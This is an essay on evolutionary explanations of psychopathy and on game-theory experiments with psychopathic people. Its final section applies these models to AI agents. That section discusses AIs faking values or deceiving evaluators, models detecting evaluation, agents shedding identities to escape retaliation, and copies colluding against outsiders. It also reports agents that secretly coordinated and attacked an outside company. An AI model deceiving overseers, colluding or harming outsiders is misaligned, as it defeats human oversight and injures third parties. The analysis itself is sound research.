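The rarity of psychopathy may need no evolutionary explanation. Researchers measure it on a continuous scale and set a cutoff near the top. If scores follow a bell curve, 1 per cent of people score above a cutoff 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and 2.3 per cent score above a cutoff at 2 standard deviations. Very tall people are rare for the same reason, and we don't need a payoff ratio to explain their rarity.

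A different cut-off gives a different prevalence without any change in the people or their earnings, which weakens any attempt to match a model to an exact figure. A modest shift in the whole population can also greatly change the share of people above a fixed cut-off. If the average score rose by half a standard deviation, the share above a cut-off that 1 per cent of people had exceeded would rise to 3.4 per cent.

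The cut-off argument does not explain why the average person is fairly cooperative, since a population of ruthless people would also have a most ruthless 1 per cent. To explain that, we still need retaliation, partner choice, reputation or punishment. The argument also does not rule out frequency dependence, which could act on a continuous trait by raising average ruthlessness when exploiters are scarce and lowering it when they are plentiful. Mealey herself assumed that the predisposition follows a bell-shaped distribution. But if selection works on the average, the people at the extreme may be a by-product of ordinary variation, and they need not ever have done well.

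### Crusio's objections

Mealey placed two separate kinds of sociopath, primary and secondary, on one continuous scale of predisposition. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, considered this illogical. He argued that a single trait in a single population cannot have two different evolutionarily stable strategies, and that if different mechanisms produce the two kinds of sociopathy, the two kinds should be independent traits.

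If born and flexible exploiters together make up one stable mixture, as Mealey could answer, frequency dependence holds their total steady but not the share who are born exploiters. Suppose exploiters settle at 2 per cent of the population, and 1 per cent of people are born exploiters. Flexible people then take up exploitation until they supply the other 1 per cent. If born exploiters increase to 1.5 per cent, flexible people supply only 0.5 per cent, and everyone's payoff stays the same. The share of born exploiters could therefore drift anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent, so Mealey's prediction of a constant inherited minority in every society needs some further assumption.

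Crusio also thought that she read too much into the genetic evidence. She cites research linking weak physiological arousal to delinquency among boys from wealthier families but not poorer ones, and takes this as a sign that the wealthier boys had a strong genetic predisposition. Crusio replied that genes and upbringing can both affect arousal. In another study she cites, boys at biological risk were 25 to 28 times as likely as other boys to have been arrested if they came from middle- or upper-class families, but only seven times as likely if they were poor. Crusio suspected that "biological risk" here meant having antisocial parents, in which case these boys' homes probably differed from the other boys' homes too.

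Scott Stoltenberg went further in the 1997 commentary. He argued that heritability estimates assume genes and environment do not interact, and that because Mealey cites many such interactions, her estimates have no clear meaning and her model fails. Mealey replied that twin studies, adoption studies and research on individual genes all point to a substantial genetic contribution, and that her model rests on its theoretical arguments in any case. Her point about the genetic evidence is convincing, but relying on the theoretical arguments makes the theory more vulnerable, because they include the prisoner's dilemma, which Colman had shown to be unsuitable.

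Crusio returned to the subject in 2004 with another article called *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, which argues that at least one alternative hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well. Mealey could not answer it because she had died in 2002, as the journal acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2006).

### Evidence that would tell the accounts apart

The accounts differ in how many children exploitative people should have, and in where such people should be common.

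| Account | Children of the most exploitative people | Where exploiters should be common |
|---|---|---|
| Stable minority | as many as other people have, but more where exploiters are unusually scarce | at similar levels wherever the payoffs are similar |
| Cycles | more while defectors are spreading, fewer while they decline | in a few communities at a time |
| Harmful mutation | fewer | at similar levels everywhere |
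| Uncertain childhood | more than less exploitative people with similar childhoods | where children grow up in danger or poverty |
| Cut-off on a continuous trait | no particular number | wherever the average score is high |

Exploiters can remain a stable minority without having more children than other people, because both types do equally well at the balance point. A finding that psychopathic people have an average number of children would therefore fit Mealey's theory of primary sociopathy better than a finding that they have many. If exploitation spreads by imitation, researchers should count imitators rather than children.

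Small differences in the number of children people have would be hard to detect. Suppose people average two children, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and psychopathic people have 5 per cent fewer. To have a good chance of finding this difference, researchers would need about 1,800 people above the cut-off for psychopathy, and at a prevalence of 1 per cent they would have to screen 180,000. Modern birth rates may also be a poor guide to the past because, as Crusio pointed out, living conditions have changed dramatically over the last few thousand years.

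Other tests look for signs that psychopathy is an evolved strategy or the result of damage. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* explains that one influential definition treats a mental disorder as a harmful failure of some mechanism to do what it evolved to do. Under that definition, evidence that psychopathy was once a viable reproductive strategy would count against classing it as a disorder. It would be a sign of such a strategy if violent psychopaths spared their relatives, who share their genes. *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* uses handedness to look for damage, because left-handedness is somewhat more common among people whose early brain development was disturbed. Stein rejects the idea that a trait must be either an adaptation or a disorder, and argues that doctors may reasonably treat psychopathy as a disorder even if it once helped people reproduce.

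Most of Mealey's evidence concerns how sociopaths differ from other people, which is consistent with all of these accounts. To test frequency dependence directly, experimenters would have to vary the number of exploiters. They could put one exploiter in some groups and several in others, let people inspect or leave their partners, and compare what the exploiters earn. If Mealey is right, in groups with more exploiters, each exploiter should earn less and the other people should become more careful. The experiment would also have to run long enough for people to relax again after the exploiters had gone, because in Mealey's theory that carelessness lets new exploiters in.

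## What studies of psychopathic people show

Researchers have tested some of these theories by watching students, prisoners and psychiatric patients play the prisoner's dilemma, counting the children of people with psychopathic traits, and looking at whom violent psychopaths attack. The table lists the main predictions and the results so far. The predictions about relatives and brain development assume that psychopathy evolved as a strategy.

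| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| People with strong psychopathic traits cheat more in games | Usually true, but not in every study |
| Retaliation makes their cheating unprofitable | Supported by one experiment with students |
| They earn less when they meet each other | Supported by one small experiment |
| They have as many surviving children as other people | Unclear |
| Violent psychopaths spare their relatives | Weakly supported |
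| They show no more signs of disturbed brain development than other people | Not contradicted, but the test is weak |
| They are rarer in small, settled societies | Untested |

### Psychiatric patients against a forgiving program

In 2008, Andreas Mokros and colleagues published an experiment with 24 psychopathic patients from two German forensic hospitals and 24 men from the general population. *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths* (Noll, Endrass and colleagues, 2012) reprinted the results and added 28 bank traders.

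Each participant imagined a water shortage lasting 40 days. Every day he could collect only his own ration or cheat by taking his neighbour's as well. He received 8 litres if only he cheated (T), 5 if neither did (R), 1 if both did (P) and 0 if only the neighbour did (S). The neighbour was a computer program that cheated only after the participant had cheated twice in a row, and stopped as soon as he did.

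A player who cheated every other day would never face retaliation and would average 6.5 litres a day. If he also cheated on both of the last two days, he could collect 263 litres in all, compared with 200 for an honest player. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, cheating every other day would bring in only 4 litres a day.

| | General population | Psychopathic patients | Bank traders |
|---|---|---|---|
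| Cheated at least once | 2 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 22 of 28 |
| Average days of cheating | 0.2 | 4.4 | 12.3 |
| Player's total litres | 200.2 | 204.9 | 201.9 |
| Neighbour's total litres | 199.2 | 181.2 | 148.2 |

The patients cheated more than the men from the general population, as the theory predicts, but more than half of them never cheated. They also gained little by cheating. A perfect cheat would have collected 63 litres more than an honest player, but the patients collected about 5 more, and the three groups' totals did not differ significantly. The patients left their neighbour about 18 litres worse off, but harming one competitor brings little advantage in a large population.

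The bank traders cheated most, although their overall psychopathy scores were close to those of the general population and well below the patients'. They scored highest on "Machiavellian egocentricity", the part of the questionnaire that measures ruthless self-interest. However, they knew the results of the first experiment before they played, and nobody paid them for the water they collected, so some may have treated the game as a contest with the psychopaths.

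### Whom they cheat

Other experiments give mixed results. A 1976 study by Cathy Widom found that psychopaths cooperated as much as other people. In *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy* (2007), Rilling, Glenn and colleagues had 30 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a brain scanner. Those with higher psychopathy scores defected more often, especially the men. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, prisoners cooperated in 55 per cent of their choices in a prisoner's dilemma, but those with higher psychopathy scores cooperated less, returned fewer favours and were more willing to take bribes.

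Part of the disagreement may come from treating psychopathy as a single trait. In *The psychopath's dilemma*, Curry, Chesters and Viding (2011) used one-shot games, in which players have no future relationship to protect. Only some psychopathic traits, chiefly Machiavellian egocentricity, were associated with less cooperation. Two people with the same total psychopathy score can therefore behave quite differently.

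People with psychopathic traits may also choose their victims. *The strategy of psychopathy* (2013) used data from the small-talk experiment described earlier, in which students chatted before an unexpected game. According to Manson and colleagues' summary of the paper, students who scored higher on callousness and manipulation were less likely to cooperate with people who had often interrupted them, or with whom they had found nothing in common, such as a mutual friend or the same subject of study.

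The researchers concluded that mildly psychopathic people cheat partners who seem unlikely to be useful to them later. This fits the rule that people gain more by cheating than by cooperating when the chance of meeting again is below c/b, because people with nothing in common are less likely to meet again. The students may also have been taking revenge for the interruptions.

PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021) reports that other players were no more likely to defect on people who scored high in psychopathy than on others, and no more likely to expect them to defect. But the game had only one round, so anyone the high scorers defected on could not retaliate or warn others.

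*The Influence of Opponent Strategy and Psychopathic Traits on Point Gains* tested retaliation more directly by having 177 undergraduates play long games against computer opponents that ranged from very harsh to very lenient. Students who scored high on fearless dominance, the bold side of psychopathy, did better than others against lenient opponents and worse against harsh ones. The theory of direct reciprocity predicts this pattern, though boldness is the part of psychopathy least connected with harming people.

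Two other studies suggest that people with psychopathic traits are less calculating than this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, people imagined playing with a stranger. Those with more of the callous and manipulative traits offered less than others, even though the stranger could refuse. The money was imaginary, so low offers carried no real risk.

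*Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* describes an experiment in which convicts played the same game. Convicts with the callous, unemotional form of psychopathy were more likely to refuse unfair offers, which someone who cared only about money would have accepted.

### What happens when high scorers meet each other

Psychopaths can remain a stable minority only if they do worse, relative to other people, as they become more common. In 2019, Testori and two colleagues had groups play a prisoner's dilemma and varied how many members scored high or low on psychopathic traits. Cooperation fell as the share of high scorers rose, but that result alone does not show how the two types' earnings compared.

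Lloyd Balbuena, Nathan Kolla and John Logan looked at earnings in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, published in March 2026. They gave students at a Canadian university a 26-item psychopathy questionnaire and recruited 60 men from the top and bottom quarters of the male scores. The men formed 9 pairs of high scorers, 8 pairs of low scorers and 13 mixed pairs. Each pair sat back to back and played 40 rounds without talking. In each round, a player earned 2.5 points if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Two players who always cooperated would each earn 100 points.

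| | 31 high scorers | 29 low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Defected without provocation | 42% | 45% |
| Defected after the partner defected | 78% | 68% |
| Average points | 73.5 | 74.0 |

The high scorers did not cheat significantly more than the low scorers. But with so few players, the experiment could have missed a real difference, and the results are compatible with high scorers having up to two and a half times the odds of defecting. The high scorers did retaliate more. The researchers treated every move as independent when they tested this difference, but moves by the same person are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than their test suggests.

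Average points were almost equal, but players' points depended on who played whom. The table shows the estimated effect of each pairing on points per round, relative to a low scorer playing another low scorer. The estimates adjust for the players' own choices and their partners' previous moves.

| | With a low scorer | With a high scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A high scorer earns | +0.54 | −0.17 |
| A low scorer earns | 0 | +0.33 |

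High scorers earned about 0.7 points less per round with each other than with low scorers, which is the pattern a stable minority requires. But the high scorers don't seem to have profited by exploiting the low scorers. The odds of defection in mixed pairs were about half those in other pairs, and low scorers did no worse in mixed pairs than with each other.

These estimates also give a stable share of high scorers under the previous section's formula for a stable mixture. T − R is 0.54 and S − P is 0.50, so the share is 0.54/1.04, or 52 per cent. The margins of error are so wide that the exact figure means little, but nothing in these results suggests a stable share near 1 per cent.

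Pairs of people who scored high on psychopathy defected at least as often as pairs who scored low. Balbuena and colleagues propose that psychopathic people deter defection by punishing it harshly, and so may promote cooperation, but if deterrence were the main effect, two high scorers should have deterred each other. Harsh retaliation on both sides can prolong a feud, as retaliation does between two tit-for-tat players after one defects by mistake.

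### Why the top quarter of students are not clinical cases

The high scorers were high only compared with other students. They averaged 65.7 on a scale from 26 to 104, or about 2.5 per item, where 2 means "disagree" and 3 means "agree", so on average they neither accepted nor rejected the psychopathic answers.

The top quarter of a group is a much broader category than people who would reach a clinical cut-off, who make up perhaps 1 per cent of the population. At that rate, four or five of the 448 men who completed the questionnaire would qualify, and possibly none of those few played the game. The questionnaire measures attitudes, such as admiration for a clever scam, and nobody interviewed the students or checked their records. The stakes were also tiny. Each point was worth one cent, so the average player won about 74 cents on top of a fixed payment.

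The experiment is therefore evidence about ordinary variation among young men. If psychopathic traits have the same effects at every level, the results may also apply to people with the highest scores. But people who score 30 on the PCL-R may differ from these students in other ways, for instance by having no fear of punishment.

### The students' strategies against tit-for-tat

Balbuena and colleagues then turned the two groups' defection rates into computer strategies and added tit-for-tat. The simulated population began with 90 per cent low scorers, 5 per cent high scorers and 5 per cent tit-for-tat players. Strategies spread if they earned more than the average. Tit-for-tat completely replaced both of the strategies based on students in all 50 runs, after about 11,000 generations on average.

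The researchers next replaced tit-for-tat with a less strict variant, which defects without provocation 15 per cent of the time and leaves 15 per cent of defections unpunished. This time the high scorers drove out both rivals in all 50 runs, though it took about 57,000 generations.

The table shows what each strategy earned over 40 rounds in the first set of runs.

| | Against low scorers | Against high scorers | Against tit-for-tat |
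|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers earn | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| High scorers earn | 81 | 75 | 78 |
| Tit-for-tat earns | 78 | 74 | 100 |

Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner, but it scores far higher with copies of itself than the other strategies do with anyone. The laxer variant scores only 86 with copies of itself, so its advantage is much smaller.

The first two rows conflict with the idea of a stable minority. High scorers earn 1 point more than low scorers against either type of student, so without tit-for-tat they would take over. In the human games, however, high scorers did badly with each other. The results probably differ because real players behaved differently in mixed pairs, whereas each simulated strategy used the same defection rates against everyone.

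The simulation's results may also depend on how it calculated average earnings. If strategies had met in proportion to their numbers, tit-for-tat would have started last, with 78.9 points against 79.8 for low scorers and 80.6 for high scorers, and its share of the population would have shrunk at first. If every match-up counts equally, regardless of how rare the players are, tit-for-tat leads from the start with 84 points, against about 79 for low scorers and 78 for high scorers. The results and the published description both suggest that the simulation counted match-ups equally. In that case, a strategy's success did not depend on how common it was, so the simulation cannot test frequency dependence.

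The usual method could also change the second result. A high scorer earns about 83 points from the laxer variant, 3 fewer than players of that variant earn from each other, so a few high scorers could not invade a population that mostly used it. The simulation therefore does not show that slightly careless reciprocators must die out.

### Children, health and parenting

Points in a game stand in for reproductive success, which a few researchers have tried to measure directly. The studies that Ene and colleagues reviewed disagree about whether people with psychopathic traits have more children or fewer. In some of them, only the interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation, were associated with having more. Some studies looked at men and others at women, and many participants were still young enough to have more children. People with psychopathic traits tend to start having sex early,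 and a man who has his children early may have more than other men at 30 but the same number at 50.

Many studies have measured sexual behaviour instead of how many children people have. People with psychopathic traits report more casual relationships and take more sexual risks, but they may not have more children than people in long marriages.

High psychopathy scores, especially for impulsive and antisocial behaviour, predict more illness and earlier death, both in the people themselves and in their children. Parents with higher scores also invest less in their children and treat them more harshly, according to both the parents and their children. They may also be less likely to support their children financially. Ene and colleagues point out that the other parent or relatives can make up for some of this neglect.

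Higher child mortality could cancel out even a real advantage in births. If psychopathic people had 10 per cent more children than others, but each child was 10 per cent less likely to survive to adulthood, they would have 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times as many surviving children. To remain a stable minority, psychopathic people must have about as many surviving children as others, but a slightly harmful trait would also produce a ratio close to 1. The existing studies are too inconsistent to distinguish between these two possibilities.

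The harm seems to come mainly from the impulsive and antisocial traits, and the possible benefits from the interpersonal ones. If so, natural selection could favour charm and manipulation while working against recklessness, and a total psychopathy score would hide both effects.

Among male convicts with callous traits, those whose parents had abused alcohol or drugs had more children than those whose parents had not, which may support the theory that psychopathy is a response to a harsh childhood. But people from such homes may have more children whether or not they are callous. *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* also cites evidence against the theory. A bad home generally predicts bad conduct in young people, but those who are callous and unemotional behave badly whatever their home is like.

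### Whether violent psychopaths spare their relatives

If psychopathy is an evolved strategy, violent psychopaths should spare their relatives, whereas a general breakdown of social restraint might put relatives at greater risk. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues tested these predictions in *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* (2012), using the files of 289 violent men assessed by a Canadian psychiatric hospital.

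The researchers looked only at the offence that had led to each man's admission. In 41 cases, the victim was a genetic relative. Men with higher PCL-R scores were less likely to have attacked relatives, though the scores explained only a small part of the variation. The result held when the researchers left out sexual assaults, in which an aversion to incest might have protected relatives.

Psychopathic men were also less likely to live with relatives, so they had fewer opportunities to attack family members. When the researchers excluded the 49 men who had lived with family, the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.065). The files do not show whether the psychopathic men had left home by choice or their families had thrown them out.

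The comparison group may also explain part of the result. Some of the less psychopathic men probably had psychoses, and mentally ill offenders are more likely than others to attack relatives. Krupp and colleagues reply that if psychopathy were a mental disorder too, psychopathic men should be at least as dangerous to their families. But this assumes all mental disorders have the same effect on how people treat their relatives. The people who scored the men for psychopathy also knew the details of their offences, which could have influenced the scores.

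The study counts against the idea that psychopaths are especially dangerous to their own families. It is much weaker evidence that psychopaths evolved to spare relatives, because living apart from relatives could have the same effect.

Many of the attacks are also hard to explain as selfish, since a man gains little by injuring a stranger and may face revenge or prison. Krupp and colleagues suggest that some may be spiteful, meaning they harm unrelated rivals even when doing so also harms the attacker. Like extortion, spite brings little advantage in a large population.

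### Signs of disturbed development

In *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (2021), Pullman, Refaie and colleagues pooled 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people, using left-handedness and mixed-handedness as signs of disturbed brain development. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the study of relatives.

People high and low in psychopathy did not differ significantly in handedness in the general population, among offenders or among psychiatric patients. In the general population, the estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.26. People with schizophrenia differ from healthy people by about 0.24 standard deviations, so the data can't rule out that psychopathy is linked to handedness as strongly as schizophrenia is.

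The researchers had expected psychopathic offenders to be left-handed less often than other offenders, since persistent offenders in general show more signs of disturbed development. They found no such difference. They reported a hint that right-handedness was more common among offenders with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits, and less common among those with more of the antisocial traits. But the link with interpersonal and emotional traits appeared only after they removed one unusual study, which had supplied 420 of the 626 participants. With that study included, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

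Normal rates of handedness would also fit other theories. Psychopaths could be the extreme end of ordinary variation, with neither disturbed brain development nor an evolved strategy. The result is weak evidence against damage as the usual cause, but it does not favour frequency-dependent selection over the alternatives.

### Companies and small-scale societies

If psychopathic behaviour is advantageous where people compete for status and can move between partners, psychopathic people should be more common in occupations with those conditions. Ene and colleagues cite a study of 203 corporate professionals in which 3.9 per cent, or about eight people, scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Even if the sample was representative, the true rate could be from about 2 to 8 per cent.

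A high rate of psychopathy in companies could arise because psychopathic people seek out corporate jobs, impress interviewers or win promotions by exploiting colleagues. One labour market study found that people with higher psychopathy scores were more likely to work in property sales, advertising and management consulting, where persuasion matters. This evidence shows that some people who reach the clinical cut-off can hold professional jobs, but not whether they do those jobs well or leave more descendants.

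When Ene and colleagues wrote in 2022, researchers had not yet made the most important comparison for the theory, between large, anonymous societies and small, settled ones. Comparisons among industrialised countries are a poor substitute. Researchers have found psychopathic traits in many of these countries, and people with higher scores tend to hold more individualistic values, but few studies have checked whether the same score means the same thing in different countries. In Iran, for example, a lack of emotion was typical of psychopathic offenders, as it is in North America, but deceitfulness and superficial charm distinguished them less clearly from other offenders. Lower scores in one country could therefore mean that it has fewer psychopaths, that psychopaths there hide their traits better, or that the test works less well there.

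Measuring psychopathy among foragers would be harder still. The PCL-R requires case files, and it counts juvenile delinquency and revoked conditional release, which presuppose courts and prisons. Researchers would also have to assess some 1,000 people to find ten psychopaths at a prevalence of 1 per cent, and only about one in three camps of 35 people would contain one. They could instead ask camp members to rate one another on traits such as deceit and callousness, then compare the ratings with how much food each person receives from others and how many of their children survive. This would test whether exploiting others benefits the exploiter in such camps, even if nobody reached the clinical cut-off.

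## Which of these mechanisms would hold among AI agents

The formulas in the earlier sections apply to any agents that deal with each other and become more or less common according to how well they do. They don't depend on genes or human nature, so these agents can include programs that trade, negotiate or write software for people. But the formulas also rely on assumptions that are automatically true of people. A person has one body, remembers who cheated him and can't make a thousand copies of himself overnight.

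### What selection means for AI systems

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. AI systems can meet these conditions. Developers keep some models and build the next ones from them. Users choose some agents over others. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and agents can copy a strategy that worked for another agent.

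Each of these processes rewards something different. Suppose an agent cheats a stranger, so that its user gains 1 and the stranger loses 3. A user who sees only the gain will keep the agent, but a developer who hears from both sides may withdraw it. Retaliation and a bad reputation therefore select against cheating only if whoever decides which agents spread sees the resulting losses and blames the agent for them.

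Testing also selects among AIs. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that models face pressure to fake good values if those that test badly don't contribute to the next generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a case in which an AI's success is the sum of its real capability and what it gains by deceiving its evaluators. In this model, AIs pass on the two traits independently, and evolution increases both.

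The paper's theoretical model assumes that deception is advantageous, but in practice that depends on how often evaluators catch it. Suppose an honest AI scores 10, deception adds 2, and evaluators discard any AI they catch deceiving them. A deceptive AI's expected score is then 12 times its chance of escaping detection, which is less than 10 only if evaluators catch it more than one time in six. The paper suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria. AIs could still exploit flaws in the scoring, but selection might no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

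A harmful trait can also spread because it comes along with a useful one. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that AI agents evolving in a simulated market developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward.

### Keeping the same identity

A victim can retaliate only against a cheat it recognises. People find it hard to change their identity, but an AI agent can return under a new account name, or its operator can delete it and start a copy. Let i be the chance that an agent still has the same identity when it next meets its partner. With a fixed identity, retaliation makes cheating unprofitable if w, the chance of another round, is above c/b. Here the partner has to recognise the cheat as well, so the condition is

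w·i > c/b.

Suppose cooperating costs an agent c = 1 and gives its partner a benefit of b = 3, and the two meet again with probability w = 0.9. Cheating is then unprofitable only if i, the probability that the agent returns under the same name, is above 0.37. An agent that returns under a new name two times out of three can cheat profitably, even though the partners are very likely to meet again. If b is 10, i only has to exceed 0.11.

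The partner must also remember what happened. If it remembers with probability m, the condition becomes w·i·m > c/b. With the same numbers, the condition narrowly fails when i and m are both 0.6, because their product is 0.36. A program that logs every dealing has a better memory than any person, but one that starts each conversation without a record of earlier ones can't remember its partners.

Treating i as a fixed number is too optimistic, though, because agents can choose when to change their names, and cheats have a reason to do so while honest agents have a reason to keep theirs. If new names are free and everyone trusts newcomers, a cheat can reduce i to zero, and then no benefit b is large enough to sustain cooperation.

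Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet. Players in their model meet at random and play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. Each round, a fraction α of players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

If nobody can change names, players can keep cooperation nearly complete by punishing only those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, everyone could threaten to stop cooperating for good after any defection, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for the whole population. Friedman and Resnick found a sturdier convention, in which newcomers "pay their dues" by helping established players, who refuse to help them in return at least some of the time. A cheat who takes a new name has to do this again.

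Dues for newcomers lower the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5 per cent if players stay for ten rounds on average, and 14 per cent if they stay for four. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. Nowak and Sigmund had earlier found that players who trust strangers outcompete those who don't, but in their model nobody could shed a bad record.

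An agent created for a single job is always a newcomer, so it would owe dues in nearly all of its dealings. An entry fee for each new name avoids this. If everyone trusts newcomers, a cheat who buys a new name after every defection earns b minus the fee each round, and an honest player earns b − c, so the fee has to exceed c. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may shut out poor ones. The fee would also have to exceed what an agent could save by cheating on its largest deal, which may be far more than an honest agent earns on small deals.

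Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an intermediary gives each person only one name for each marketplace or forum. With the right encryption, the intermediary can certify a name without knowing whose it is. For AI agents, someone would have to decide who is entitled to a name. If every copy of a program could claim one, new names would be as easy to get as before. If each person or company got one name for all its agents, the agents would share a reputation, and the operator would have reason to stop any of them from cheating. The system still fails if people lend out their identities, as Friedman and Resnick also mention.

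### Leaving, warning and punishing

A roving cheat does well only if it finds new victims quickly, and a program that can contact thousands of others at once may hardly need to search. A human cheat exploits victims one after another, so the first can warn the rest, but copies of a program could exploit all of theirs at the same moment.

AI agents can also pass on warnings instantly, which helps reputation work, but an operator with a thousand accounts can just as quickly post a thousand matching false reports. Reports then protect people only if someone knows which accounts are run by the same operator.

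Punishment works in the models because strategies with fewer points become less common, so a fine of 3 points makes cheating rarer. An AI agent that ceases to exist after one job has no later income to lose, and if its operator starts it again the next day, the fine hasn't made it any rarer. For punishment to work on such an agent, the loss has to reach its operator or developer, or lead one of them to retire it.

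Inspecting partners may become easier. In Frank's model, the share of defectors settles at k/(R − S), where k is the payoff an inspector gives up to inspect a partner. People have to inspect each partner separately, but testing one copy of an AI model gives evidence about all its copies. If a test takes 1,000 units of payoff, split among 100,000 users who share the result, k is only 0.01 for each user. With Frank's payoffs (R − S = 4), the share of defectors would then settle at 0.25 per cent instead of 25 per cent. This depends on copies behaving the same way in use as in the test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* cites evidence that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Instructions from a dishonest operator can also make copies of an honest model behave differently.

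### Copies that recognise each other

In most of the models, exploiters do badly when they meet each other. Copies of the same program may be able to avoid this by recognising each other and cooperating, while still exploiting everyone else.

The table shows how this changes the contest with tit-for-tat at b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, assuming the copies recognise each other from the first round.

| Share of defectors | Tit-for-tat players earn | Ordinary defectors earn | Defectors that help their own copies earn |
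|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 11.6 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 60% | 7.4 | 1.2 | 13.2 |

Ordinary defectors do better than tit-for-tat players only when they make up more than 94 per cent of the population, but defectors that help their own copies need only about 45 per cent. The change is greater in Chicken, where exploiters that never fight each other do better than cooperators at any share of the population. Exploiting would then no longer pay less as exploiters became more common, which is the negative frequency dependence that Mealey relied on to explain why sociopaths stay rare. Other programs could try to imitate the sign that copies use to recognise each other, which would make it less reliable, but copies may be able to check their shared origin in ways that outsiders can't fake.

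METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, so they were cooperating with each other while harming outsiders.

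### When a harmful type starts out common

Evolutionary stability means that a population can resist a new strategy that starts out rare. A human trait has to spread over generations, but a software update can change a large part of a population of AI agents in a day, so a new strategy among them may not start out rare.

Suppose one developer supplies 60 per cent of the agents in a market and releases a version that always cheats. If the other 40 per cent play strict tit-for-tat, they still do better than the cheaters and can recover. They can't recover if they play the generous version from the earlier table, which needs 61 per cent of the population to spread among defectors, or win-stay lose-shift, which needs 56 per cent. If the new version cheats other agents but cooperates with its own copies, it does better than even strict tit-for-tat.

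A market with ten developers of equal size would be much safer. One bad release would leave 90 per cent of the agents unchanged, which is enough for all three strategies. But if they all built their agents on the same underlying model, a fault in that model could appear in all the agents at once.

Developers can also withdraw a release as quickly as they made it, a defence that human societies don't have against sociopaths. It works only if the developers notice the problem, are willing to act, and still control all the copies.

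### Whether reciprocity would protect people

The agents discussed so far have been roughly equal. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that reciprocity will not protect people from AIs far more capable than they are, because people will have too little to offer in return.

The condition w > c/b shows why. Here b is what a person's help is worth to the AI, and c is what the AI gives up by helping him. If c = 1 and w = 0.9, b must be more than 1.11. The condition doesn't include what the AI's help is worth to the person. Even if that help would save his life, the AI would have no selfish reason to give it once his help was worth only 1 to the AI.

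People can make up for this as long as they can retaliate in other ways. If they can inflict a loss h on an AI that cheats, for instance by cutting off its access to computers, the condition becomes w(b + h) > c. Even if people have nothing useful to offer, an h above 1.11 is enough. This protection disappears if the AI can hide its cheating or stop people from retaliating.

Hendrycks expects that AIs might well reciprocate with each other, and that kinship would lead them to favour each other over people. Under biologists' standard rule, selection can favour helping a relative when rb > c, where r measures how closely the helper and recipient are related. Identical copies have an r of 1, so selection can favour help between them whenever b exceeds c, even if they never meet again. r is effectively zero between an AI and a person.

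### Wild evolution or domestication

Hendrycks argues more broadly that competition among companies and countries will subject AIs to natural selection, which usually produces selfishness. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dog breeding also meets those conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. They think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

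Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI systems are domesticated by that standard, since people decide which models to develop, release and discard. They add that domestication doesn't make a system safe. People have bred fighting dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AIs for killing.

Hendrycks would reply that no single breeder is in charge, and that companies in a race will accept more dangerous systems. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under economic competition, helped by regulation and, in aviation, by customers who cared about safety. They admit that AI has many more uses than either, so regulators have more kinds of failure to foresee, and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. But they note that breeders worked for centuries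 without understanding genes, and that the plants and animals they bred sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but did not become selfish.

The comparison with aviation doesn't fully apply to sociopathy, because customers avoid unsafe aircraft to protect themselves, while an agent that cheats strangers on its user's behalf makes its customer richer. Consumer choice should therefore protect users much better than it protects the people their agents deal with, who have to rely on retaliation, liability laws and regulation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich and argues that selection for usefulness makes AIs sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. This argument has the same weakness, since an agent that will do anything to please its user can still exploit everybody else.

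Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that a clever AI could pretend to be docile to pass selection. They reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which the evolutionary argument was supposed to show. For selection to produce such an AI, selfishness and deceit would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them.

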